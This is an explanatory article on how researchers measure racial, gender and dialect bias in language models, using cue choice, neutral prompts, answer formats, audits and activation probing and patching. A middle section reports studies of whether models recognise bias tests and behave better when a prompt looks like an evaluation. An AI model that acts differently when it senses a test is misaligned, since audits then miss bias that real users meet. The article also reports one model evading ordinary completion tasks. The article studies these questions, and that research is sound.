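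The dialect also affected decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

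Hofmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to training that teaches models to avoid open racism but not prejudice against a dialect. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. The later model's associations with "African Americans" were much more positive, but its associations with the dialect had not significantly changed. The cue is not the only difference between the two tests, because the model describes a whole group in one and the writer of a single tweet in the other. All 12 models are now outdated.

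Naming a group doesn't always make a model more careful. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 mini, which of two writers should take which job, house or workshop. In 88 per cent of the comparisons that differed significantly, the models showed more stereotyping when told that one writer used a dialect than when shown a text in that dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect. The result doesn't contradict Hofmann's, because the German prompts contained the name of a dialect, whereas Hofmann's contained the name of a racial group. Telling a model that someone speaks African American English would be a closer comparison.

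How race is indicated can also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 avoided the task 630 times when the user's profile said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no profile. Nearly all of these were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals.

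Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit labels. Their counts also suggest that simply mentioning a race or nationality increases evasions, because the White and Singaporean profiles each produced about 424 on average. But every profile also gave the user's job and asked for help, unlike the version without a profile. A profile with the job but no race would show how much of the increase in evasions came from the label. The dialect condition used a single rewritten instruction, so its result may depend on that wording.

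A larger medical audit found almost no gap with either kind of cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026, compared labels with names on the same cases, using 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six passed a less strict correction within one configuration. All six used labels, and in each the Black patient got a higher pain rating or was more likely to be offered an opioid.

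The estimated differences were similar with labels and names, although the significance tests might suggest that only labels matter. On a scale of 0 to 10, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without step-by-step reasoning rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names. Only the difference with labels remained significant after the correction. Across 17 configurations, the median difference between Black and White patients was 0.03 points with labels and 0.02 with names.

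The audit also shows how a single name can create a gap. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, rated patients of other groups an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, though both names stood for a White man. A study that used only Greg Baker could have reported that the model takes White men's pain less seriously. The audit had no neutral version, so it can't show whether a label raised the ratings for Black patients or lowered those for White men.

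### Matching the neutral version to the cue

A gap in how a model treats users is specific to the cue that conveys gender or race, as well as to the group. For example, the claim that a model gives Black users worse legal advice is incomplete without the cue, such as a label stating their race or their use of dialect. Similarly, a prompt is neutral only with respect to the cue the researcher removed. Removing that cue may leave others in place, and it can also remove other content from the prompt.

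| Cue removed | What else disappears | A closer neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The line of stored memory | The same line, describing the user as "a person" |
| Name | The line of stored memory, and hints of age, class or religion | The same line, with a user number |
| Earlier conversation | A long text, a topic and a tone | A conversation of similar length on the same topic, with no sign of who wrote it |
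| Dialect | The original grammar and vocabulary | None, because every text uses some variety of the language |

In studies of dialect, Standard English has had to serve as both the neutral version and the White one. These studies can therefore measure a gap between two ways of writing, but they have no third, unmarked version to test which race a model assumes by default.

Using several of the other cues can test an estimate of the default. In the hourly-rate example, labels give $100 for men and $94 for women, the neutral version gives $99, and p (the share assumed male) is 5/6. If names are a weaker signal, so that the model responds to them a third of the time and otherwise answers as if it had seen no name, the averages become $99.33 for men's names and $97.33 for women's. The gap shrinks from $6 to $2, but p is still (99 − 97.33) / 2 = 5/6.

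If including any name also adds $1, the averages become $100.33 and $98.33. The gap is still $2, but p falls to 1/3. Cues that differ only in strength should therefore give the same estimate of the default, apart from chance error. If labels and names give clearly different estimates, at least one of them is changing the answer in some other way. If the estimates agree, that is weaker evidence that neither cue does this, because both could have a similar mention effect.

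## How do the wording and format of the question change the gap?

Researchers can also keep the person and the cue fixed and change the question. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested favoured women for hiring but not for pay. These results needn't contradict each other, because hiring and pay are different decisions. A gap is harder to interpret if it changes with the wording or answer format while the decision stays the same.

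### Prompts that look like bias tests

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied which pronouns models use for a person whose gender the prompt doesn't state. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction, because both features are common in bias tests. The table shows the four versions of one task.

| | No instruction | Instruction |
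|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is" | "What word immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair?" |
| Gender mentioned | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair?" |

In the other three tasks, models continued a description, chose a word from a list or chose a sentence. Some of these tasks don't work without an instruction, so they had fewer versions. Gao and Kreiss tested six open models, the largest being Qwen 2.5 32B. All six are now well behind the leading models.

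For each prompt, they calculated how the model divided its probability between "he", "she" and "they". They measured the distance between two versions as

D = ½ (|h₁ − h₂| + |s₁ − s₂| + |t₁ − t₂|)

where h, s and t are the shares for the three pronouns. Suppose a model gives "he" 70 per cent, "she" 20 per cent and "they" 10 per cent, and mentioning gender changes these to 40, 20 and 40. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, because 30 per cent of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another.

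The average distance was about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (around 0.6) than adding an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B was the main exception and responded little to the mention of gender. Across the models, prompts that looked more like bias tests produced more "they" and less "he", while the change in "she" varied. The models seem to have left gender open when they wrote "they", because only 1.5 per cent of those answers later stated a gender.

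The distance can be large even when a model still favours the same gender. In the example above, the model abstains much more often after the change, but "he" still makes up 67 per cent of the gendered pronouns, down from 78 per cent.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the published word-list task, the options included "He" and "She" when the prompt didn't mention gender, but "He" and "They" when it did. That difference alone could have made models choose "they" more often. Gao and Kreiss also didn't test a control prompt, such as a paraphrase that left gender out, so some of the increase may reflect the ordinary sensitivity to wording that Yang and colleagues measured in medical questions. But that sensitivity wouldn't obviously favour "they" in model after model.

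All the prompts concerned physical attributes, such as baldness or a moustache. These can be strong cues to gender even when the prompt doesn't state it, so a model that writes "he" for someone with a moustache is mostly using evidence. The results may not apply to prompts that mention jobs or ask for advice.

Gao and Kreiss also tested a smaller change that kept the answer options the same. They put the words "Gender Bias Test:" before questions from an existing benchmark, such as whether women or men prefer studying a subject. The bias score of Flan-T5-xxl, the largest model they tested, fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and a smaller model's score went from 0.42 to −0.10.

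However, the answers also became much less varied. For Flan-T5-xxl, their entropy fell from 0.96 to 0.35. If entropy was measured in bits and only two answers were possible, the model went from a nearly even split to giving one answer about 93 per cent of the time. If a model answers "women" for every subject, it no longer links particular subjects with men, so its bias score may fall even though its answers are no more balanced.

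### Counting choices or reading probabilities

The distances above come from the model's internal probabilities. Gao and Kreiss also had each model answer every prompt ten times and counted the pronouns it wrote. The shifts between wordings were larger in these counts than in the probabilities. They conclude that counting choices amplifies bias, but they compared shifts between wordings, not gaps between men and women.

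A small change in probability can cause a large change in what a model writes if it changes which answer is most likely. Suppose "he" falls from 55 to 45 per cent and "they" rises from 45 to 55, so the distance between the probabilities is 0.1. If the model always writes its most likely pronoun, it switches from "he" every time to "they" every time, and the distance between the shares of written answers is 1.

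Chance also inflates the counts. If a model were equally likely to choose "he" or "they", the share of "he" answers would differ by 0.18 on average between two batches of ten answers to the same prompt. Larger batches would reduce this error.

Counts are better for studying what users will read, while probabilities can reveal a lean too small to change the answer. But probabilities can mislead. When the association prompts had no instruction, 61 to 100 per cent of the models' answers contained no pronoun, so comparing the probabilities of "he" and "they" describes answers the models would seldom give.

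### Multiple choice, scales and free text

A question's answer format can change which model looks most biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models 360 questions about gender as multiple choice, agree-or-disagree statements and open questions. Half had no answer in the text, so the right response was to abstain. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased on open questions.

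The models abstained more when they could answer in their own words, which lowered their bias scores. But another model sorted these answers into categories and put refusals, evasions and off-topic replies under "unknown", so some of the drop may come from the sorting. On the agreement scales, average bias was often near zero because strongly stereotyped answers cancelled out strongly counter-stereotyped ones.

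The layout of the question can also change the measured bias. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 layouts. The layouts differed in how the options were marked, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, and in whether the answer came before or after the explanation. On questions whose text gave the answer, the gender bias score of GLM 4.7 Flash ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 across layouts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ranking of the models also changed. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) had found the same with other changes to the prompt.

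For a typical model and topic, layout accounted for 55 to 61 per cent of the variation in scores on this benchmark. With 22 layouts and five runs of each, chance alone would give about 19 per cent, so layout does affect scores. But the rest of the variation came only from differences between repeated runs, so if a model answers very consistently, layout can account for most of the variation while hardly changing the score.

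### A reversal between rating and ranking

Audits of the same models have produced conflicting results on whether they favour or penalise minority applicants. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the task format can explain this. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used names to signal race and gender, which made 600 versions. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among several appeals.

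| Claimants compared with White claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower, not significant |
| Asian | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

The gap clearly reversed direction only for Asian claimants, and all the differences are small. But an audit using only ratings would have reported an advantage for Asian claimants, and one using only rankings would have reported a penalty.

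When models divided money, the result depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals were identical apart from the names, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised prompts, each person described a different problem, and Lukk rotated the names so that no group always had the same problem. The median model split the money equally in only 2 per cent of these race comparisons and 28 per cent of the gender comparisons. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

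The obvious comparison can therefore hide differences, but the $121 may not all be bias. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gaps and ignored their direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of canceling out. When a model always splits the money equally, these chance differences disappear too.

### Does the reversal appear in hiring, lending and triage?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested this in September 2026 with 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 profiles each of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and gave every profile the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

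For each combination of the three domains and three formats, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with White names, and women's names with men's. None of these 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, for example, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

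To find out what the study could have detected, Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted differences, but the two smallest are indistinguishable from zero. The disputed effects are about that small, so the planted differences show only that the method would have detected a much larger bias.

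The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's 0.09. The data are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.084 points, so they only narrowly rule out one as large as Lukk's. A small advantage may well exist, because the rating gap in lending was nearly the same. When two models repeated the hiring ratings with step-by-step reasoning switched on, their gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

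Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data on the hiring rankings after seeing the first result. In the combined data, the estimated difference between Black and White names was 0.008 positions, and the data rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. The estimates for the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian names but no significant difference for Black names. Both the main test and the extra data concerned Black names, so even in hiring they don't quite test Lukk's result. Vohra and Ravikiran compared rating with ranking for Asian applicants and found a difference of −0.02 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.29 to 0.24, is far too wide to exclude effects as small as Lukk's.

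The researchers also allowed ties in the rankings, whereas Lukk treated ties as invalid. The researchers suggest that forcing models to rank equal candidates may have produced part of the reversal. That explanation looks weak for the disguised prompts, because models in the new study never tied candidates in those prompts, even though they could, and the Asian penalty in Lukk's data was slightly larger in disguised prompts than in obvious ones.

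When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models, both effects were in the same directions as in the original study, but neither was significant. The reversal may be specific to charitable appeals, or it may be too small for a study of this size to detect.

### List position and unequal applications

In the audit, the order in which candidates were listed affected the rankings as much as race or gender did. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049. The data are not enough to conclude that list order mattered more, because the uncertainty range for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

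The position effect is 0.11 positions, which is much smaller than the one Rozado found in choices between two CVs but larger than the 0.067 in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran kept this effect from distorting their comparisons by placing each race in each position equally often.

The researchers were less careful when they first tested wording. They reran some of the hiring ratings with two paraphrases of the instruction, one of which began "Review the application below" instead of "Below is an application under review". With that paraphrase, Black names seemed to receive a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect in the main study.

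The cause was how they had assigned names to applications. To save requests, they didn't give every name to every application, and more of the White names happened to go on the stronger ones. With the paraphrase, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names averaged 3.43. With the original instruction, the same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39. The gap was therefore 0.42 points (0.32 standard deviations) with the paraphrase and 0.43 points without it, so the wording barely changed it.

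In the faulty version, the names and applications were no longer matched pairs, so the result reflected the quality of the applications as well as the response to race. When the researchers compared the same applications in a statistical model, the estimate changed from −0.32 to −0.01. They then collected new data in which each application appeared equally often with names from every group, and again found no effect of wording.

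### Do models recognise a bias test?

Lukk suggests that the splits may be equal because models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. If so, audits may miss bias that appears in ordinary use. Another possible explanation is that the prompts resemble bias tests in the models' training data, and the models repeat the answers that usually go with them. A third is that equal treatment is correct when the appeals differ only in a name.

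Vohra and Ravikiran added a placebo that helps judge between these explanations. In some rankings, the four applications differed only in the applicants' race, and in others only in a detail such as a hobby. The models tied all the candidates every time in both cases, so Lukk's equal splits needn't reflect special caution about race.

The models may still have interpreted the hobby comparison as a bias test. The researchers showed each model one of its earlier prompts and asked what the prompt was for, either with a list of possible purposes or as an open question. The table gives the share of answers in which the model called the prompt a test of fairness or bias.

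| What differed between the candidates | With a list | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Only race | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Race and qualifications | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, but not race | 74% | 5% |

The last row shows that the list suggested the answer, since those prompts compared no demographic groups. When asked the open question, models rarely identified the disguised tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in measuring whether models recognise tests in general, where a question that works well for one model can do little better than chance with another.

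Models recognised a test exactly when the applications were otherwise identical, so this experiment can't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of having nothing relevant to compare. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect of recognition more directly by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested, but the bias was towards the models' own values, so the same experiment is still needed for gender and race.

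A model can change its behaviour without understanding that it is being tested. It could have learned that "they" often follows discussions of gender, just as it learns other word associations. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that their pronoun results show such understanding.

### Why did wording affect pronouns more than the race gap?

Changing the wording shifted about half of the probability between pronouns in one study, but barely changed the race gap in hiring ratings in another. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

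Gao and Kreiss measured a change in the answers to a neutral prompt. They had no labelled versions, so their study can't show whether wording changed the gap between them. The answers can change while the gap stays the same. For example, if a new wording raised the hourly rate by $10 for both Daniel and Laura, the gap would still be $6. Vohra and Ravikiran did measure a change in the gap, but they gave every applicant a name, so their study can't show whether wording changed a default.

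The changes in wording also differed greatly. "Review the application below" means much the same as the original instruction, whereas asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the question. Wording can greatly affect decisions too when it changes what the model should consider. When Lukk told models to judge who was "most deserving of support", the typical gap between people whose need had outside causes and people whose own choices had contributed to it rose from $165 to $381.

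A model can change a pronoun and still do the task equally well, but its rating of an applicant also depends on experience and qualifications, so wording may affect the rating less. The hiring study also used much newer models. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

The effect in hiring may be small only when the instructions are short and plain. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen résumés for interviews and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. Four open models had racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap rose to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made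 little difference.

In the same study, three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The effects of two changes to a prompt therefore can't simply be added.

By contrast, *Minimal But Conditional* found that gaps by race and gender in three newer models stayed very small, even with a looser prompt and language about fitting a company's culture. Newer models may be more consistent, but the two studies also used different résumés and prompts.

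Telling a model to be fair can widen the gap. In tests of Gemma and LLaMA, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that two such instructions more than doubled a racial gap in hiring. Others made the models reject every applicant, which removes the gap, but the decisions are not useful.

### Neutral prompts that ask about gender

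A prompt can leave a person's gender unstated and still ask about it. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models completed sentences such as "The gender of the person is likely". In the control version of one test, they answered "female" 14.2 per cent of the time, though the other answers may not all have been "male". Mentioning something associated with women, even when the person had no active involvement with it, raised the figure to 34.8 per cent.

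These prompts are neutral because they state no gender, but the answers, like the guesses that Panda and colleagues collected, may not match what the model does when nobody asks. The pronoun results suggest that mentioning gender can make a model abstain more often, so a low rate of "he" on these prompts doesn't show that the model will avoid "he" elsewhere. A high rate may partly reflect pressure to guess.

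Asking about gender can still be useful if all three versions include the same question. In the hourly-rate example, the averages were $100 for Daniel, $94 for Laura and $99 for the applicant, which gives p = 5/6 if there is no mention effect. But suppose mentioning gender lowers every offer by $2. The averages for Daniel and Laura already include this reduction, but the average for the neutral prompt doesn't.

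Suppose the researcher adds "State the applicant's gender if you know it" to all three prompts. If mentioning gender a second time has no further effect, the figures for Daniel and Laura stay at $100 and $94, while the figure for "the applicant" falls to $97. The estimate of p becomes (97 − 94) / 6 = 1/2, which is correct in this example.

The labelled versions are a partial check, because their averages shouldn't change when the researcher adds the sentence. But the sentence might also change which gender the model assumes, or stop it from assuming one. The neutral average would then change for two reasons, and the new estimate would describe a model that has just been asked about gender, which may behave differently from one that hasn't.

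## Can looking inside the model show whether it assumed a gender?

Adding a question about gender to a neutral prompt can change how the model treats the person in it. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can instead examine the numbers it computes while processing the neutral prompt and check whether they already indicate a gender.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that each layer uses the current list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. By the middle layers, the activations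 for the word "applicant" can carry information from earlier words in the prompt.

Probing can show whether a model's activations contain information about gender. A researcher collects the activations for many texts about men and women, trains a small program (a probe) to predict gender from them, and applies the probe to a new text. Activation patching can show whether changing the activations changes the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, copies some of its activations into a run on a second prompt, and compares the second answer with the one the model gives without the copied activations.

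Companies rarely let outsiders look inside their models, so most studies use small open models. Those discussed below are all much less capable than the leading models.

### Turning female patients into male ones

Zack and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with a particular disease. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied patching to the same task in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, using OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with a similar skew. Women made up 98 per cent of the sarcoidosis patients it described, compared with about 64 per cent of real patients in the United States. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94 per cent and about 76 per cent.

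The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt "The patient is Male" and save the activations for "Male" at one layer. The researchers took these from the part of the layer that processes each token separately.
2. Run the model on a request for a patient with, say, multiple sclerosis, and replace one token's activations at the same layer with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to give the patient's gender as "Male".
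4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

The researchers measured the change with a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

p is the probability of "Male" before the patch, and p* is the probability after it. If the patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the increase is 0.47 out of a possible 0.94, so the score is 0.5. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that makes "Male" certain scores 1.

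Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the network, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activations from that position unchanged did not switch the patients' gender. When the researchers multiplied the copied activations by 2 or more, the model described every sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patient as a man, and the descriptions remained about as fluent as before.

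The source prompt didn't have to state a gender. After scaling, activations for the word "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer also made every patient a man. Activations from a request about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8 to 96 per cent without scaling. Outside medicine, the "prostate" activations changed "she" to a male pronoun in 25 of 26 cases, in sentences such as "The nurse was fired because".

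A word that only implies a gender can therefore produce an internal signal that affects what the model writes. But "prostate" is about as strong a cue as "Mr", so this result is weak evidence of what happens when the model reads "the applicant".

Information about race was spread across more layers. Patches had an effect at layer 4 as well as at layers 18 to 20, and how well they worked depended on the race. Before patching, the model made 74 per cent of its hepatitis B patients Asian. A "Hispanic" patch made 98 per cent of them Hispanic at layer 4 but only 1 per cent at layer 19. Patching layers 18, 19 and 20 together also made 98 per cent Hispanic. No patch made more than 61 per cent of the patients White. A study that looked at only one layer could easily miss information about race.

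### Inserting a gender into neutral hospital notes

Ahsan and colleagues then ran a test much closer to a neutral prompt. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, leaving out any that mentioned depression or conditions specific to one sex. They replaced words such as "she", "Mrs" and "female" with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression.

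The researchers then kept the wording fixed and inserted a gender into the model's activations. They copied the activations for "Male" or "Female" from a source prompt, doubled them, and inserted them at the last token of the question in layer 18. When the question also asked for the patient's gender, the model answered with the inserted gender about 95 per cent of the time.

The model predicted depression more often when the researchers inserted a female gender for the patient. The table compares this gap with the one they found when they stated the gender in words, and gives the same comparison for race.

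| Difference in predicted risk | Inserted internally | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White patients | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The close match for gender may be partly luck, because the inserted figures are averages over four wordings of the question, while the stated ones come from a single wording. The inserted gap for race is nearly twice the stated one, but its uncertainty is so large that the two may not differ.

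Unlike stating a gender in the prompt, inserting one into the model's activations keeps the words the same in both versions, so the gap can't come from the wording of a label or name. The patch could still have side effects, because the activations for "Male" may carry other information from the source prompt. Copying activations from a placebo sentence, such as "The patient is Tall", would help to measure these side effects.

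The notes may also still contain cues to gender. They all came from women, and a sample prompt in the paper includes the words "year old woman". This can't explain the gap, since both versions share the same notes, but it would matter to anyone using the notes to find out which gender a model assumes by default.

### Why an inserted gender doesn't reveal a default

The experiment shows that the model can use a gender when researchers insert one, but not that it had already assumed one from the neutral notes.

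Suppose one model assumes that every patient whose gender is unstated is a woman, and another assumes nothing. If researchers insert "Male" and then "Female" into both, the two models could produce the same 3.5-point gap, because the inserted gender overrides any the model had assumed. Patching creates two labelled versions, much as writing a gender into the notes would. The unpatched notes are the neutral version, and Ahsan and colleagues don't report how often the model predicted depression for those. Even if they had, comparing the three rates would raise the same problems as comparing written answers, including a possible mention effect.

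The experiment with patient descriptions has a similar limitation. Patching the last token of "multiple sclerosis" shows that researchers can insert a gender there, but it doesn't prove that the model's own preference for female patients comes from that token.

To show that a neutral text led the model to assume a gender, researchers need to start with the activations the model produces for that text alone. They can test whether those activations contain gender information by using a probe that includes "no gender" as a possible output. If the probe detects a gender, they can remove that information and check whether the model's answer changes, which tests whether the model uses it.

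### Reading neutral conversations

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated users who opened with a line such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions" and then asked for advice six times on neutral subjects, such as bread or watching movies. A probe classified each user as female, male, non-binary or "no information". The researchers also checked which gender the model assigned the highest probability as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is".

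The table gives the results at the end of the neutral conversations, worked out from the differences the researchers report.

| Model | Probe says male | Probe says female | "Male" likeliest next | "Female" likeliest next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 36% | 25% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5% | 0% | 85% | 16% |

For Llama and OLMo, the probe hardly ever classified the user as male or female, but the next-word measure favoured women in every Llama conversation and men in most OLMo ones. The next-word measure has no "unknown" option, so one gender always comes out ahead, however small its lead. The probe is a better test of whether a model assumes a gender by default because it does have that option.

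Gemma's results are harder to interpret because the probe leaned towards men and the next-word measure towards women. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the probe's readings for Gemma as increasingly random. They had trained the probe only on opening lines, so it may not work well on long conversations. The 61 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of a male default unless a second probe, trained on full conversations, gives the same result.

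Another weakness is that the researchers also added the unfinished sentence before taking the probe's readings, so the model had already processed text about gender by then. A stricter test would read the activations before adding the sentence.

The probe detected responses to residual cues. The share of Gemma users it classified as female rose from 36 to 93 per cent when the conversations covered stereotypically female subjects. Yet none of the three models named the stereotyped gender when the simulated user asked "What is my gender?", so asking a model directly can fail to reveal an association that is visible in its activations.

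### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can predict gender accurately even if the model never uses that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with gender. If most of the nurses in its training texts are women, it may learn to detect nursing and predict "female" for any nurse.

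A very flexible probe can find patterns in noise. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on those, the original probe's success with gender is only weak evidence that the model encodes gender.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. Their probe detects whether the model will call a statement true or false. They broke the activations down into features, which are patterns associated with particular concepts. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse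 in models that count objects in pictures, where some activations affected the answer although probes could recover little information about the count from them.

Removing the information a probe relies on is a better test of use. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction along which the probe reads gender, the edited activations are

h − (h · w / |w|²) w

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number to predict gender, so w is (1, 0). Removing the part of h that lies along w leaves (0, 4), with the second number unchanged. If the model's answer changes, the removed information probably affected it, although the edit may also have removed information other than gender.

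An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) report both outcomes in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They found a feature in two Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they asked the smaller model to describe patients with cocaine abuse, without stating a race, 88 per cent of the patients it described were Black. Turning the feature off reduced this to 46 per cent.

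This is close to the measurement needed to detect a racial default, because the prompt stated no race and the researchers removed information instead of inserting it. Turning off an unrelated feature for comparison would show how much of the drop came simply from disturbing the model.

On more realistic medical questions, the models' preferences between "yes" and "no" depended on whether the notes described the patient as Black or White. But when Ahsan and Wallace turned off all the race features they had identified, those preferences changed by less than 3 per cent, so race must have affected the answers mostly through something other than those features. They suggest that information about race may be more spread out in complex tasks, and entangled with medical concepts.

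### What removal could reveal about a default

Researchers could also remove gender information to distinguish a default from a mention effect, which they cannot do from average answers alone. In the hourly-rate example ($100 for Daniel, $94 for Laura and $99 for the applicant), suppose they remove the gender direction from all three prompts. If this works, the gap between Daniel and Laura should disappear, with both offers becoming, say, $97. The applicant's new average would then depend on which explanation was correct.

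| Share assumed male (p) | Mention effect (d) | Daniel and Laura after removal | Applicant after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $0 | $97 | $97 |
| 1/2 | −$2 | $97 | $99 |
| 1 | $1 | $97 | $96 |

The remaining difference between the labelled and neutral averages is the mention effect. Once researchers know d, they can work out p. In the second row, the neutral average stays at $99 even though the model assumed a gender each time, because the effects of assuming men and women cancelled out. The individual answers should still become less spread out.

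The calculation is valid only if the edit removes the model's representation of a specific gender without changing the mention effect. It also requires an assumed gender to change the offer as much as a stated one does. Removing a random direction from the model's activations on the same prompts would serve as a control.

### Ambiguous pictures

Researchers have tried removal on neutral input, using pictures instead of text. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models that accept both pictures and text. They generated pictures of workers with hidden or featureless faces, 60 for each of 15 occupations, and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

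When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When they asked for a one-word guess, male or female, the four models labelled hairdressers male in 88 to 97 per cent of the pictures, although 92 per cent of hairdressers in the United States are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four models usually labelled female.

The researchers looked for associations inside the models by comparing the activations for each small patch of a picture with a balanced list of male and female words. For each patch, they took the 20 nearest words, subtracted the number of male words from the number of female ones, and divided by 20. A patch whose nearest words were 14 female and 6 male would score 0.4.

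The scores for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the last layer, while the scores for firefighters leaned male throughout. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the models suppress female associations before they answer.

The fall is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. After the last layer, a model computes its next word from the final token's activations alone, so the picture's activations at that layer don't affect the output. A female association could fade from them because the model has already passed the information to other tokens, or because it has stopped using that part of the picture. When the researchers gave one model only the names of occupations, without pictures, female associations grew stronger towards the last layer.

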